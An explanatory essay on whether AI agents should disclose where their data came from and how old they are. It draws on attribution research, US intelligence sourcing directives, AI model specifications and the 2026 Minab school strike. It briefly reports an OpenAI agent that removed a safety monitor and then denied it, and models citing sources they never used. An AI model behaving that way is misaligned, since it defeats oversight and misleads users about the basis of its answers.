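# Should AI agents report where their data came from and how old it is?

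## What it means to report where data came from and how old they are

An AI agent is an AI model that takes several steps with tools, such as a search engine or a database, to complete a task. For example, a company might ask an agent to choose a supplier of cardboard boxes. The agent searches the company's files, opens a price list, checks its earlier notes on deliveries and names a supplier. Often the buyer reads only the name. Whether the agent should also report which data it based the choice on and how old those data are depends partly on whether buyers would use the report and partly on whether the report would be true.

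An agent can get the data in its answer from retrieval, stored notes or parametric memory. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the request and passes them to the model. Stored notes are text that the agent saved in an earlier session, for example that a supplier delivered late in March. Retrieved passages and notes both go into the context, which is the text that the model has before it when it answers. Parametric memory is what the model learned in training and can state without reading anything, so the context holds no record of it. A model can name the capital of Germany from parametric memory, and it may produce a box price from two years ago in the same way. A reader can't tell from the wording of the answer which source the price came from.

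Provenance is the general word for where the data behind a conclusion came from and what people or programs did to them on the way. *PROV-Overview* (2013), a guide from the web standards body W3C, describes it as information about the things, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which others can use to judge its quality. Data lineage is a recorded chain from a result back through each step to the original source. If the supplier issued its price list in dollars and a clerk converted the prices to euros in a spreadsheet, the lineage would include the clerk's exchange rate, which a link to the spreadsheet alone would not give.

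The agent can state what data it used, which is a self-report, or the software around it can log what the agent requested, received and did, which is a system record. A model writes a self-report the same way it writes the rest of its answer, and can make the same kinds of mistakes in it.

Freshness is how well data match the current state of what they describe, and data that no longer match are stale. Age is only a clue to freshness. A two-year-old price list is still fresh if the supplier hasn't changed its prices, while a list of fuel prices may be stale by the evening. Data can also go stale after careful checking. In *EA-Graph*, a study of agents that write software, Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) rate the strength of the evidence for a claim separately from its freshness, because a claim that an agent proved on Monday can become false after a change on Tuesday. They object that ordinary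 stored notes record where the agent checked a claim but not the content it checked against. If one value in a table later changes, the program may still run and the note stays the same, so the agent gets no warning in its next session.

### Received, supports, used

An agent might tell a buyer that a supplier is cheapest at 42 cents a box and name the autumn price list as its source. The buyer could take this to mean that the agent received the list's text in its context, or that the list supports the statement, so anyone who opens it will find 42 cents there. The strongest reading is that the agent used the list, so that a different price in the list would have led to a different price in the answer.

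An agent can easily receive a price list without using it. For example, it might take 42 cents from parametric memory and then cite the list because the list happens to agree. An agent can also use the list but misread it, quoting the bulk price for a small order, so that the list shapes the answer without supporting it.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers with retrieved passages in its context. Correctness requires only that the cited document support the statement. Faithfulness also requires that the model retrieved the document and that the document had a causal effect on the statement, so a correct citation can be unfaithful.

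Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when someone asks for the capital of Germany. One document in its context names Berlin as the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model cites the nightlife page, a reader can catch the mistake by opening it. If it cites the page about the capital, the citation is correct, but the reader can't tell whether the model took the answer from that page or already knew it and looked for a page that fitted. Wallat and colleagues call fitting a source to a known answer post-rationalization. Some systems always do this, because the model writes its answer first and the software then searches for documents to attach. If the model is asked to write the answer and its citations together, the citations can at least be faithful, meaning that they name the documents the model actually used.

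If the list really does give 42 cents, a buyer who opens it and checks the price has most of what a citation can offer. But other things the buyer infers from the citation may be wrong, above all the date. If the agent got the 42 cents from training, the date on the price list doesn't show how old the agent's figure is, and the agent may go on answering 42 cents after the supplier issues a new list next month. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) write that every citation makes two claims, that the passage supports the statement and that the passage produced it. Measured failure rates for the second range from about 1 percent of checkable claims to more than half of citations, depending on the model and the test.

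*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) draws a related distinction between two kinds of attribution. A corroborative attribution points to a source that supports the output, while a contributive attribution points to a source that influenced the model in producing it. Worledge and colleagues apply "contributive" to training documents, and Abbas and colleagues extend the term to passages in the context. A corroborative source can be one the model never saw. For example, a lawyer can check a model's draft of a legal document against local law that was in neither the training data nor the context. The lawyer may separately want to know which documents the draft's concepts came from.

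Different people can check the three claims. Someone with the system's records can confirm what the agent received. Anyone with the source, enough time and some knowledge of the subject can judge whether it supports what the agent said. Whether the agent actually used the source is much harder to establish, and usually requires changing the source and running the model again.

### The dates on one price list

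A supplier publishes a price list on 1 September with prices that were correct on 15 August. A company's agent reads the list on 6 December and uses it to recommend the supplier that day. The company sends the order on 20 December.

| Date | Event | Age on 6 December | Age on 20 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | The prices were true (as-of date) | 113 days | 127 days |
| 1 September | The supplier published the list | 96 days | 110 days |
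| 6 December | The agent read the list | 0 days | 14 days |

An agent would be telling the truth whether it reported that the data were "retrieved today" or that they were 113 days old. Only the as-of date, the date on which the data were true of the world, bears directly on what the boxes cost. The reading date does rule out an old copy from the agent's own notes. It also shows that the list was still up on 6 December, which is some evidence that nobody had replaced it, although companies and public offices often leave old pages up.

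A recent web search can still return outdated information. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put questions about voting in ten US states to six AI models in June 2026, with web search switched on. One question was how long Arizona voters have to fix a ballot signature that officials cannot verify. Five of the six models said five business days after Election Day, but a newer law had changed this to five calendar days for the 2024 to 2026 elections. In 2026 that meant Sunday 8 November, so a voter who trusted the old rule could have turned up two days late, on Tuesday the 10th. Because nearly all the models made the same error, de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that up-to-date pages were hard to find.

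Across all ten states, 6 percent of the answers to ordinary questions in English were outdated and another 6 percent were inaccurate in some other way. The researchers had picked the states partly because their rules had recently changed, so the national rate is probably lower. The two most accurate models were the one that cited the fewest sources and the one that cited the most, so the number of citations did not indicate accuracy.

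A larger test, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), came out just before the November 2026 midterm elections. In it, Gardner reported on seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9 percent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Gardner counts outdated and inaccurate answers together, so it is hard to say how much a date would have helped. If an answer rested on last cycle's rules, an as-of date could at least have shown the voter that it might be outdated, but an invented deadline has no as-of date to report.

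Text seldom shows that it is out of date. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes tests in which the old and current versions of a fact are worded identically except for the value that changed. An earlier test set included a marker that identified the old facts, and removing it cut the accuracy of ordinary retrieval systems by up to 14 points. Those systems had relied on the marker, and a document such as an old price list rarely has one.

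A date may not be enough for the model either. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested models on the same evidence at two dates, once while it was still valid and once after something newer had replaced it. Changing the date alone made little difference to what the models concluded. Adding a statement of when the evidence stopped applying led Qwen-72B, a large open model, to switch to the current answer in all 50 cases. Smaller models improved less. "Prices valid until 30 November" would probably help the agent choosing boxes more than "prices as of 15 August".

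The order came two weeks after the recommendation. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) argues that a decision should be judged when someone carries it out. By that standard, the relevant age of the data is 127 days.

### What "probably still current" would have to mean

A cautious agent may add that a figure is "probably still current". An agent is well calibrated if its statements prove true about as often as its stated confidence implies. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 percent of the days given an 80 percent chance of rain.

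Testing the agent's phrase in this way requires a number for "probably", a meaning for "current" and a day on which to check. Suppose "probably" means 80 percent. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a simple test for "current", under which a document stops being current once another has replaced it, on or before the date in question. Someone could then take a hundred price lists to which the agent attached the phrase and find out whether the supplier had replaced each list by the day of the order. If about 80 were still current, the agent was calibrated. If only 55 were, it was overconfident. If 97 were, it was underconfident, and buyers wasted time on phone calls.

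Calibration can fail simply because time passes. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) scored question-answering systems trained on answers from 2018 against the correct answers for 2021, by which time 48 percent of the answers had changed. One system's accuracy fell from 37.9 to 17.1 percent, but its confidence did not fall because the system itself had not changed. The paper measured calibration by sorting the answers by confidence into ten equal groups and averaging the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. For the same system, that average gap rose from 0.22 to 0.43.

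The researchers predicted how long each kind of fact tends to last, and lowered the system's confidence when more time than that had passed since training. This cut the calibration error by 50 to 60 percent. The systems were small by today's standards, but the idea carries over, because the knowledge stored in a model's parameters also has a date.

A cruder method is to let confidence fade on a fixed schedule. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for running agents that, by default, halves the confidence in a stored fact every 30 days. Full confidence in the box prices would fall to about 7 percent by 6 December if the count started on 15 August, but would still be 100 percent if it started on the day the agent read the list. Neither number is calibrated unless box prices change at that pace.

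An agent that attaches "80 percent" to every list may be well calibrated on average and still not help the buyer decide which supplier to ring. De la Fuente and colleagues more often found the opposite fault in the election answers they studied, where models stated recently changed rules without mentioning that the rules might have changed.

### Four answers

There are four main answers to whether agents should report their sources and dates.

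- The agent should state the source and the as-of date with every conclusion that matters. The buyer then sees "prices of 15 August" before the order goes out and can ask the supplier for a new quote.
- The software should keep the record and show it on request. Most buyers only want the supplier's name, and a log of what the agent received does not rely on the agent's account of itself.
- The agent should check stale data again or refuse to use them, instead of labeling them. Hsu and colleagues designed their memory system on this principle: if any fact behind an answer has changed since the agent verified it, the system withholds the answer and lists what needs checking.
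- The agent should show no sources until someone has established that they are faithful. Wallat and colleagues do not go that far, but they supply the main reason for it, which is that a correct citation to a source the model never used is hard to spot and fosters misguided trust.

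## Rules that ask analysts and AI models to disclose their sources

US intelligence analysts already work under a rule close to the first of those answers, which is to give a source and a date with every conclusion that matters. An analyst who tells a cabinet secretary that a foreign army is short of fuel is in much the same position as the agent choosing boxes, because the reader can't see the reports behind the conclusion and may act on it within days. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, issues directives on what must accompany such a conclusion.

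### What the intelligence directives require

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) requires an endnote each time the text cites a source directly or "a specific aspect of analysis" depends on one. Aspects of analysis include judgments, estimates, alternative hypotheses and confidence levels. For example, if an analyst has only moderate confidence that there is a fuel shortage because only one defector reported it, the confidence level itself needs an endnote. The 2007 version called for sourcing for "all significant and substantive reporting" on which judgments depend, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*. The current version no longer limits the requirement to significant reporting.

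ICD 206 lets analysts list background reading separately, but not if the list's only purpose is to show how much research went into the product. So the required citations are for sources that the analyst used. A cited source should also support the claim, and if its relevance isn't immediately clear to a reader who opens it, the text has to explain it. Analysts should cite the most original source that is fit for use, which for the boxes would be the supplier's own price list, not the clerk's spreadsheet.

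The endnote gives the originator, a title, an identifier that lets the reader find the source, and the date of issue, publication or posting. If the analyst can't tell when a web page was posted, the endnote gives the date of access instead. None of these is an as-of date, which ICD 206 handles through the source descriptor, a short account of a source's strengths and weaknesses that belongs in the main text if possible. The directive calls for a descriptor when the information in a source comes from a significantly different time than the publication. If a ministry publishes troop numbers in September that it counted in March, the descriptor should mention March. The gap for the price list is 17 days, which probably isn't significant for cardboard boxes but could be for fuel, so the analyst would have to decide.

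The glossary of ICD 206 lists "age and continued currency of information" among the things a descriptor may cover, along with possible deception and the source's access, motives and expertise. The phrase refers to both how old the information is and whether it still holds. For example, "Satellite image from 2019, no later image available" would give the age of the information and make clear that the analyst doesn't know whether it still holds.

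ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, or ICD 203, repeats the phrase. Analysts should also name the causes of their uncertainty, including how current their information is, and explain how these affect the judgment, so a date alone is not enough. A buyer told only "Prices of 15 August" would have to work out what the date implies, whereas an analyst writing to this standard might add that the supplier usually raises prices in the autumn, so 42 cents may be too low. ICD 203 also gives words of likelihood fixed meanings, so "probably still current" would mean a 55 to 80 percent chance that the information is still current.

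Neither directive sets a maximum age for data or requires an as-of date for every source. ICD 203 lists age among the factors that a description of a source "can include". It also requires analysis to be timely, but this means only that analysis must reach readers while they can still act. An analysis of old data can easily meet that requirement.

ICD 206 also applies only to the types of product that the agencies have put on a central list, so they decide in advance, by type, which conclusions matter. A company could make a similar list for its agents that includes, for example, purchases above a certain sum and anything that touches on law or health. The directives may change. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list of them, carries a notice that the policies are under review.

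### Web pages, bought data and AI output

A more detailed standard, ICS 206-01, applies the sourcing rules to information that anyone can read or buy. Its current version took effect on 2 December 2024, according to the blog post *ICS 206–01*. Pangea Research, which publishes guidance on open-source work, explains that the general directives did not tell analysts how to cite a social media post, how to document their use of an AI tool or how to handle data that a commercial provider has collected and repackaged. Repackaging can obscure the data's lineage, because the provider's file may carry this month's date while some records in it are years old.

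Web pages also change, so ICD 206 requires agencies to keep a record of any source that is dynamic or short-lived, such as an internet posting or a phone call, for at least a year. A link and an access date show that the analyst opened a page on 6 December, but only a saved copy shows what was on it. The same is true when an agent reads a supplier's website, and the agent's software can easily save a copy.

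Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser on open-source intelligence, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that analysts who use answers, inferences, judgments or scores from an AI system can cite them under the new standard, along with how the system determined them. If an analyst's report used the box agent's recommendation, a complete citation would name the agent and explain how it reached the recommendation, including the sources it used. The analyst could add that explanation only if the agent or its software had kept the information. Rasmussen's colleague Jason Barrett called the standard foundational and expected some people to find it incomplete.

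### The argument from honesty

ICD 206 justifies its rule on the grounds that it makes analysis more credible and helps readers judge the sources. Honesty is another reason to disclose sources, and it applies to an agent even where no directive does. A buyer who reads "The supplier charges 42 cents" will take that as today's price because the sentence is in the present tense. If the agent has read that the prices are from 15 August and leaves this out, the buyer will think the figure is better supported than it is, even if the price hasn't changed.

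The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, counts it as lying by omission if a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth (OpenAI, 2025). The date of a price meets this description if the buyer would have phoned the supplier on seeing it. The rule doesn't cover an agent that never noticed the date, because the omission wasn't deliberate. But under the same section, models should also be forthright about their knowledge and confidence, especially where a reasonable user might find something surprising or consequential. Most buyers would be surprised to learn that a recommendation made today is based on prices from 113 days ago.

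Readers also know things that the agent doesn't. A buyer who heard in October that the price of paper had jumped can give less weight to a price list from August, but only if the agent shows the month. Better calibrating the agent would not fully replace showing the date, because the agent can't take into account what only the buyer has heard.

Recording sources also helps after something has gone wrong. If the supplier withdraws the list because of a misprint, a company that recorded the source of each recommendation can find every other order based on that list. Without those records, it has to check all its orders or accept that some may be wrong.

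All this supports disclosure only where the source or date could change what somebody does. An answer naming the capital of Germany, for example, doesn't need an as-of date.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) show that an August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice.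 The October 2025 wording is therefore still a reasonable guide to the details, though some may have changed.

That wording treats outdated information as one of several causes of uncertainty, whether the information is outdated because the model's training ended or because circumstances change quickly. OpenAI suggests phrases such as "If my information is up to date". The model should express uncertainty whenever the uncertainty would or should influence what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake would have serious consequences. However, this is only a "guideline", OpenAI's term for an instruction that context alone can override. The rule against lying is a step stronger, because only an explicit instruction can override it. So the model has a firm duty to give a date if omitting it would deceive the user, and otherwise has to use its judgment.

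Models also use their judgment about citations, which they should provide "when appropriate" as they describe different views on a topic. The sections on honesty and uncertainty don't require answers to include a date, although several of the example answers that OpenAI approves of do include one.

One of these examples is about the population of Paraguay. The answer that OpenAI rejects gives 6,109,644 and attributes it to the 2022 national census. The approved answer follows a web search and gives approximately 6,972,807 "as of January 8, 2025", citing the website Worldometer, which works from United Nations data. OpenAI faults the rejected answer, even though it names its source and year, because the knowledge is probably out of date and the model called the figure current without looking for a newer one.

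But the two figures are 14 percent apart, and a country's population rarely grows that much in two or three years. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the two sources' methods. The date in the approved answer doesn't help the reader understand the gap, since it doesn't show when anyone last collected the underlying data. An analyst following ICD 206 would have cited the United Nations figures directly and described their age if it mattered. Giving both numbers and noting that they disagree would help the reader even more.

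The 2025 version of the Spec differs from the intelligence rules on some points. ICD 203 assigns "probably" a range of percentages, while OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. This makes conversation more natural but leaves "probably still current" without an agreed meaning. The Spec also says that when a program will read the output, the model should return exactly what the developer's format asks for. If the format has a field for the supplier but none for the date, the output will omit the date even if the model would otherwise report it. The developer can fix this by adding a date field.

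The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on context, which covers earlier conversations, memories and material from tools. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade press, calls this section the most interesting part for companies that run their own agents. According to Newsroom America, the section is meant to explain how such material should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Mowshowitz summarizes one piece of its advice as to work the information in silently or naturally where possible.

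A model can use many remembered preferences without saying so. A vegetarian who asks for a recipe doesn't want to be told each time that the model remembers. Saying nothing is worse when the remembered fact may be out of date. If the box agent passes over a supplier because of its note about a late delivery in March and doesn't mention this, the buyer can't reply that the supplier has since changed its carrier. The advice is about people and their wishes, so a model need not apply it to facts about suppliers. But an agent's notes often contain both, and a model that has learned to use people's preferences without mentioning them may do the same with facts about suppliers.

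Anthropic takes a different approach in its constitution for Claude, which sets out what kind of model it wants Claude to be. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the gap has widened with the new Spec. Emphasizing character leaves more to the model's judgment. A conscientious adviser would tell a client about to place an order that a price is from August, even without a rule about price lists. But judgment is harder to audit, because a reviewer can count missing endnotes in intelligence reports, whereas they would have to argue case by case over whether a well-meaning adviser should have mentioned a date.

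Neither approach guarantees the behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and KIberblick notes that companies can find out how closely the models follow it only by using them.

### The objection from length

An agent may open sixty pages to choose a supplier. If it listed every page with three dates each, few buyers would read the whole list, and the one date that mattered would be hard to find.

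The intelligence agencies faced the same problem. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, or ICD 208, says readers should be able to discover and retrieve the sources "while avoiding exhaustive source listings", and ICD 206 uses the same phrase. ICD 208 ranks its principles, with knowing what the customer needs first, meeting the analytic standards second and transparency last. Its stated reason for shorter lists is to speed up decisions about reusing a product, so sparing readers' patience is at most part of the motive.

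The agencies solve this by spreading the information over several places. They put the main message first, briefly describe a source's quality in the text where it bears on a judgment, and put the rest in endnotes. ICD 206 also strongly encourages a summary statement on the sources as a whole, covering their weaknesses, where they conflict, and which matter most to the key judgments. This statement is more important in more complex products. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a model should similarly report the key points about the side effects of its actions first and provide a detailed audit trail on request.

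For the boxes, this would mean reporting "42 cents a box, supplier's prices of 15 August" and putting the sixty pages behind a link. The source and date add five words, so length is a weak reason to omit them, though it is a good reason not to print the whole log.

Choosing the five words is harder. A recommendation may rest on prices from August, a delivery note from March and a credit check from last week. Showing only the newest date would make the recommendation look more current than it is. Showing the oldest is safer, but it may draw attention to a source that barely affected the recommendation. The most useful date is that of the source that would change the recommendation if it turned out to be wrong, so the agent has to know what its conclusion depends on. A short disclosure therefore requires the agent to know more about its own reasoning than a long one does. Experiments on readers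 address whether people look at even a short disclosure.

When a crisis leaves analysts too little time to source a product fully, ICD 206 lets their agency send it out anyway, provided that it reissues the product with the sources within 30 days. That delay may be acceptable for an archive, but it would be too long for the buyer, because 30 days from 6 December is 5 January and the order goes out on 20 December. An agent also needs such an extension less, since its software can log each source as the agent opens it.

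### The objection from confidentiality

Naming a source can expose a person or reveal a file that the reader has no right to see. For example, a company's agent might recommend against a supplier because an employee complained about it in confidence.

The intelligence rules handle this by varying the sourcing with the reader. An agency may leave details out of an endnote if they are more secret than the text, as long as someone with the right access can still find the source. Versions for wider circulation should keep whatever sourcing is safe to share, while public versions omit all of it. ICD 208 also requires the facts, judgments and confidence levels in the less secret version to agree with those in the original, so an agency that withholds its reasons for being only moderately confident must still say that its confidence is moderate.

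For an agent, the equivalent would be something like "based partly on an internal document from November that I can't share". The buyer learns that there is a source, roughly how old it is and whom to ask about it. Even this can reveal too much, for example if only one employee dealt with the supplier in November. The agent may then have to omit the date as well, but it can still say that it has left something out.

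OpenAI's 2025 version is less open in the extreme case. If a straight answer would reveal information that a higher-ranking rule protects, the model should answer as if it did not know the information. OpenAI prefers even an outright lie to revealing something confidential, though it limits this to instructions explicitly marked as confidential and expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use. It reasons that a determined user could otherwise reconstruct a secret from a series of refusals. That makes sense for hidden instructions, but it would be a poor rule for the sources of a recommendation, because a buyer who sees no sign of a gap will assume that the list of sources is complete.

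Confidentiality is a reason to show some readers less detail about the sources than others, but not to withhold the sources from the buyer's own company, which usually owns the files the agent read.

### Where the comparison with analysts breaks down

The directives rely on the institution around the analyst. ICD 203 requires each agency to review its products regularly against the standards and use the results in training. ODNI runs a wider review and prepares findings for Congress, and an ombuds office looks into complaints about bias or politicization. A reader with doubts can call the analyst and ask what the judgment is based on, and an analyst who invented a source would risk their career.

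An AI model has no career to lose, and questioning it is less useful than questioning an analyst, because its explanation is only another self-report. Such reports can be false. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A single incident is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that an agent's statements about its own actions need outside checks. Relying on one document among sixty is also a far less definite event than removing a monitor.

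A strict rule could make matters worse, because an agent that must give a date with every conclusion may invent a plausible one when it has none. ICD 206 lets analysts give the date of access instead, and a rule for agents would need a similar option, such as "undated, read on 6 December". Training on approved examples carries a similar risk, since a model can learn to begin sentences with "As of" without learning to check anything.

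The contrast between analysts and models is smaller than it first looks, because human analysts also make up their minds and then look for a report that fits, and they may not notice they are doing it. Models are easier to examine in one respect, since researchers can change a document and run the model again, but they can't make an analyst forget a report and repeat the analysis.

Some parts of ICD 206 therefore apply to AI agents better than others. The system record can supply a source's title, its publication date and the time the agent opened it, and a company could require these today. The main requirement of ICD 206 is to cite what the analysis depends on, and the agent's own account is least reliable on this point, given how often the models in Abbas and colleagues' tests cited passages they had not used.

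Even when a sourcing rule works and someone flags the age of the data, decision-makers can bypass the warning, as they did before the strike on a school in Minab.

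## The Minab school strike and the bypassed warnings about old data

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The US military's main intelligence database still listed the site as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, although the school had been separate from the base for about ten years. CNN's sources said that the military's systems also contained warnings that information on targets in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders went ahead anyway.

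The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not published its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Nearly everything known about the decision therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. A preliminary assessment had found the US at fault by 11 March, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). President Trump still said "I don't think it was us" in late June, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By July he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was a possible cause.

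Counts of the dead differ. In March, OPB reported at least 165 civilians killed, and another report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave at least 175 deaths. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, 182 in all. The lowest and most detailed count comes from the Minab prosecutor, who listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child, which makes 156. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives that breakdown. Crust News is a small outlet hostile to the Trump administration, but O'Connor also gives 156 dead, 120 of them children. Most reports describe a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils. When the Associated Press published its reconstruction in July, there was still no complete list of the dead, and nobody had established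 how many munitions hit the school.

### How the database entry became false

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the Guard base inside one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The database entry apparently dates from before the fence, when it made sense to treat the whole compound as military. After the fence went up, the entry was out of date for at least nine years.

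By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch at the site, according to a Chinese-language summary of the US coverage, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. One of CNN's sources similarly described a separate surveillance tool that picked up the changes, and said the findings never reached the database. Both accounts may refer to the same note.

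US intelligence therefore had two records of the same piece of land, and the planners used the wrong one. The analyst's note was six or seven years old on the day of the strike but still accurate, because the site was still a school. Comparing the two records would have shown that one of them was wrong, even without a new satellite image.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which collects intelligence on foreign militaries, supplied the data containing the false entry. Ynetnews' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* cites a person familiar with the preliminary findings, who said that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, took its target coordinates from that data. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators also looked at the work of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which examines satellite images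 of potential targets.

Coordinates show a planner where the missile should go, but not which satellite image led someone to call the place a military base, or when that image was taken. No published account describes what else the Centcom planners could see when they opened the entry. A citation of the kind that the US sourcing directives require would have shown them where the classification came from. It still wouldn't have led them to the 2019 note, because nobody had linked that correction to the entry.

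The Decoder reports that the DIA oversees both the old target database, MIDB, and its successor, MARS, and that the move to MARS is behind schedule. When asked about the flaws and the delay, the agency did not address them directly, but said its assigned analysts carry out thorough analysis. A new database would help only if it included what analysts had written elsewhere. Copying the old entry into MARS would have given it a recent date without correcting it.

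Some targeting experts want software to automatically check each target against public services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. The school even had its own website, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Public maps have errors too, and an enemy could label a missile depot as a school, so a mismatch would be a reason to look again, not to drop the target. But the check would take little effort, and it would work even when nobody knows how old the military's own entry for a target is.

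### What CNN's sources said about the warnings

In early July, three sources told CNN that commanders had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. According to The New Arab's summary of the report, the alerts were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Cohen's follow-up, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said that commanders did this for "expediency", as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

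Analysts had not been able to update all the information before the attack began. Commanders could have postponed strikes on unchecked targets, but the plan for the opening day was very large. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor.

Nobody has said publicly how many of those targets carried a warning. If there were twenty, staff could probably have checked them all in a few days. If there were eight hundred, heeding the warnings would have delayed most of the opening attack, and commanders would have learned little from a warning on any one site, since nearly every site had one. Even then, staff could have started by checking the sites in towns, where a mistake was most likely to kill civilians.

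Checking this site would not have taken long. In September, according to Crust News, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the building was easy to recognize as a school, and that leaving the old entry in the database was worse than simple negligence. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

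CNN's account has weaknesses as evidence because its sources are anonymous and Cohen doesn't say where they work. That matters because the story shifts some of the blame from the people who maintained the database to the commanders who used it. However, a US official who defended the Pentagon's handling of the inquiry also told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. When The New Arab asked about the warnings, the Pentagon referred it to Centcom, which did not reply.

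A fuller review of the intelligence might have settled some of this. After a notable strike, analysts, usually from the DIA, normally go through all the relevant satellite images and other sources. Cohen's sources said the Pentagon had not asked for this review as of early July, and one said Centcom had "locked down the investigation". The US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace the review. The investigators gave their findings to Centcom in April, and on 19 May Centcom's commander said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to expect no publication before the midterm elections of 3 November.

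### What part AI played

The AI system in question is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a program the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. In the Iran war, Maven combined intelligence from many sources and helped staff choose targets and weapons. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, by a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

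Early accounts blamed people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators also pointed to AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes the failures they identified as outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

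These accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines, because relying too much on software is a human mistake. Some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets, according to the summary on 凤凰网. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was responsible neither for the underlying data nor for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, the staff were counting on a check that Palantir did not consider its job, and they may have taken the lack of a flag as a sign that the data were good. The buyer of cardboard boxes would make the same mistake by assuming that the agent would have mentioned that the prices were old.

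The database entry would have been just as wrong without Maven, and the US military has made comparable mistakes before. Crootof (2026) blames how the military selects targets, not its use of AI, and cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Another strike, in 2021, killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

AI could still have made a mistake like this more likely by speeding up the work. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, said that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that simply copies existing military tasks can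 speed up that type of error, but that the larger risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or an AI made the decision.

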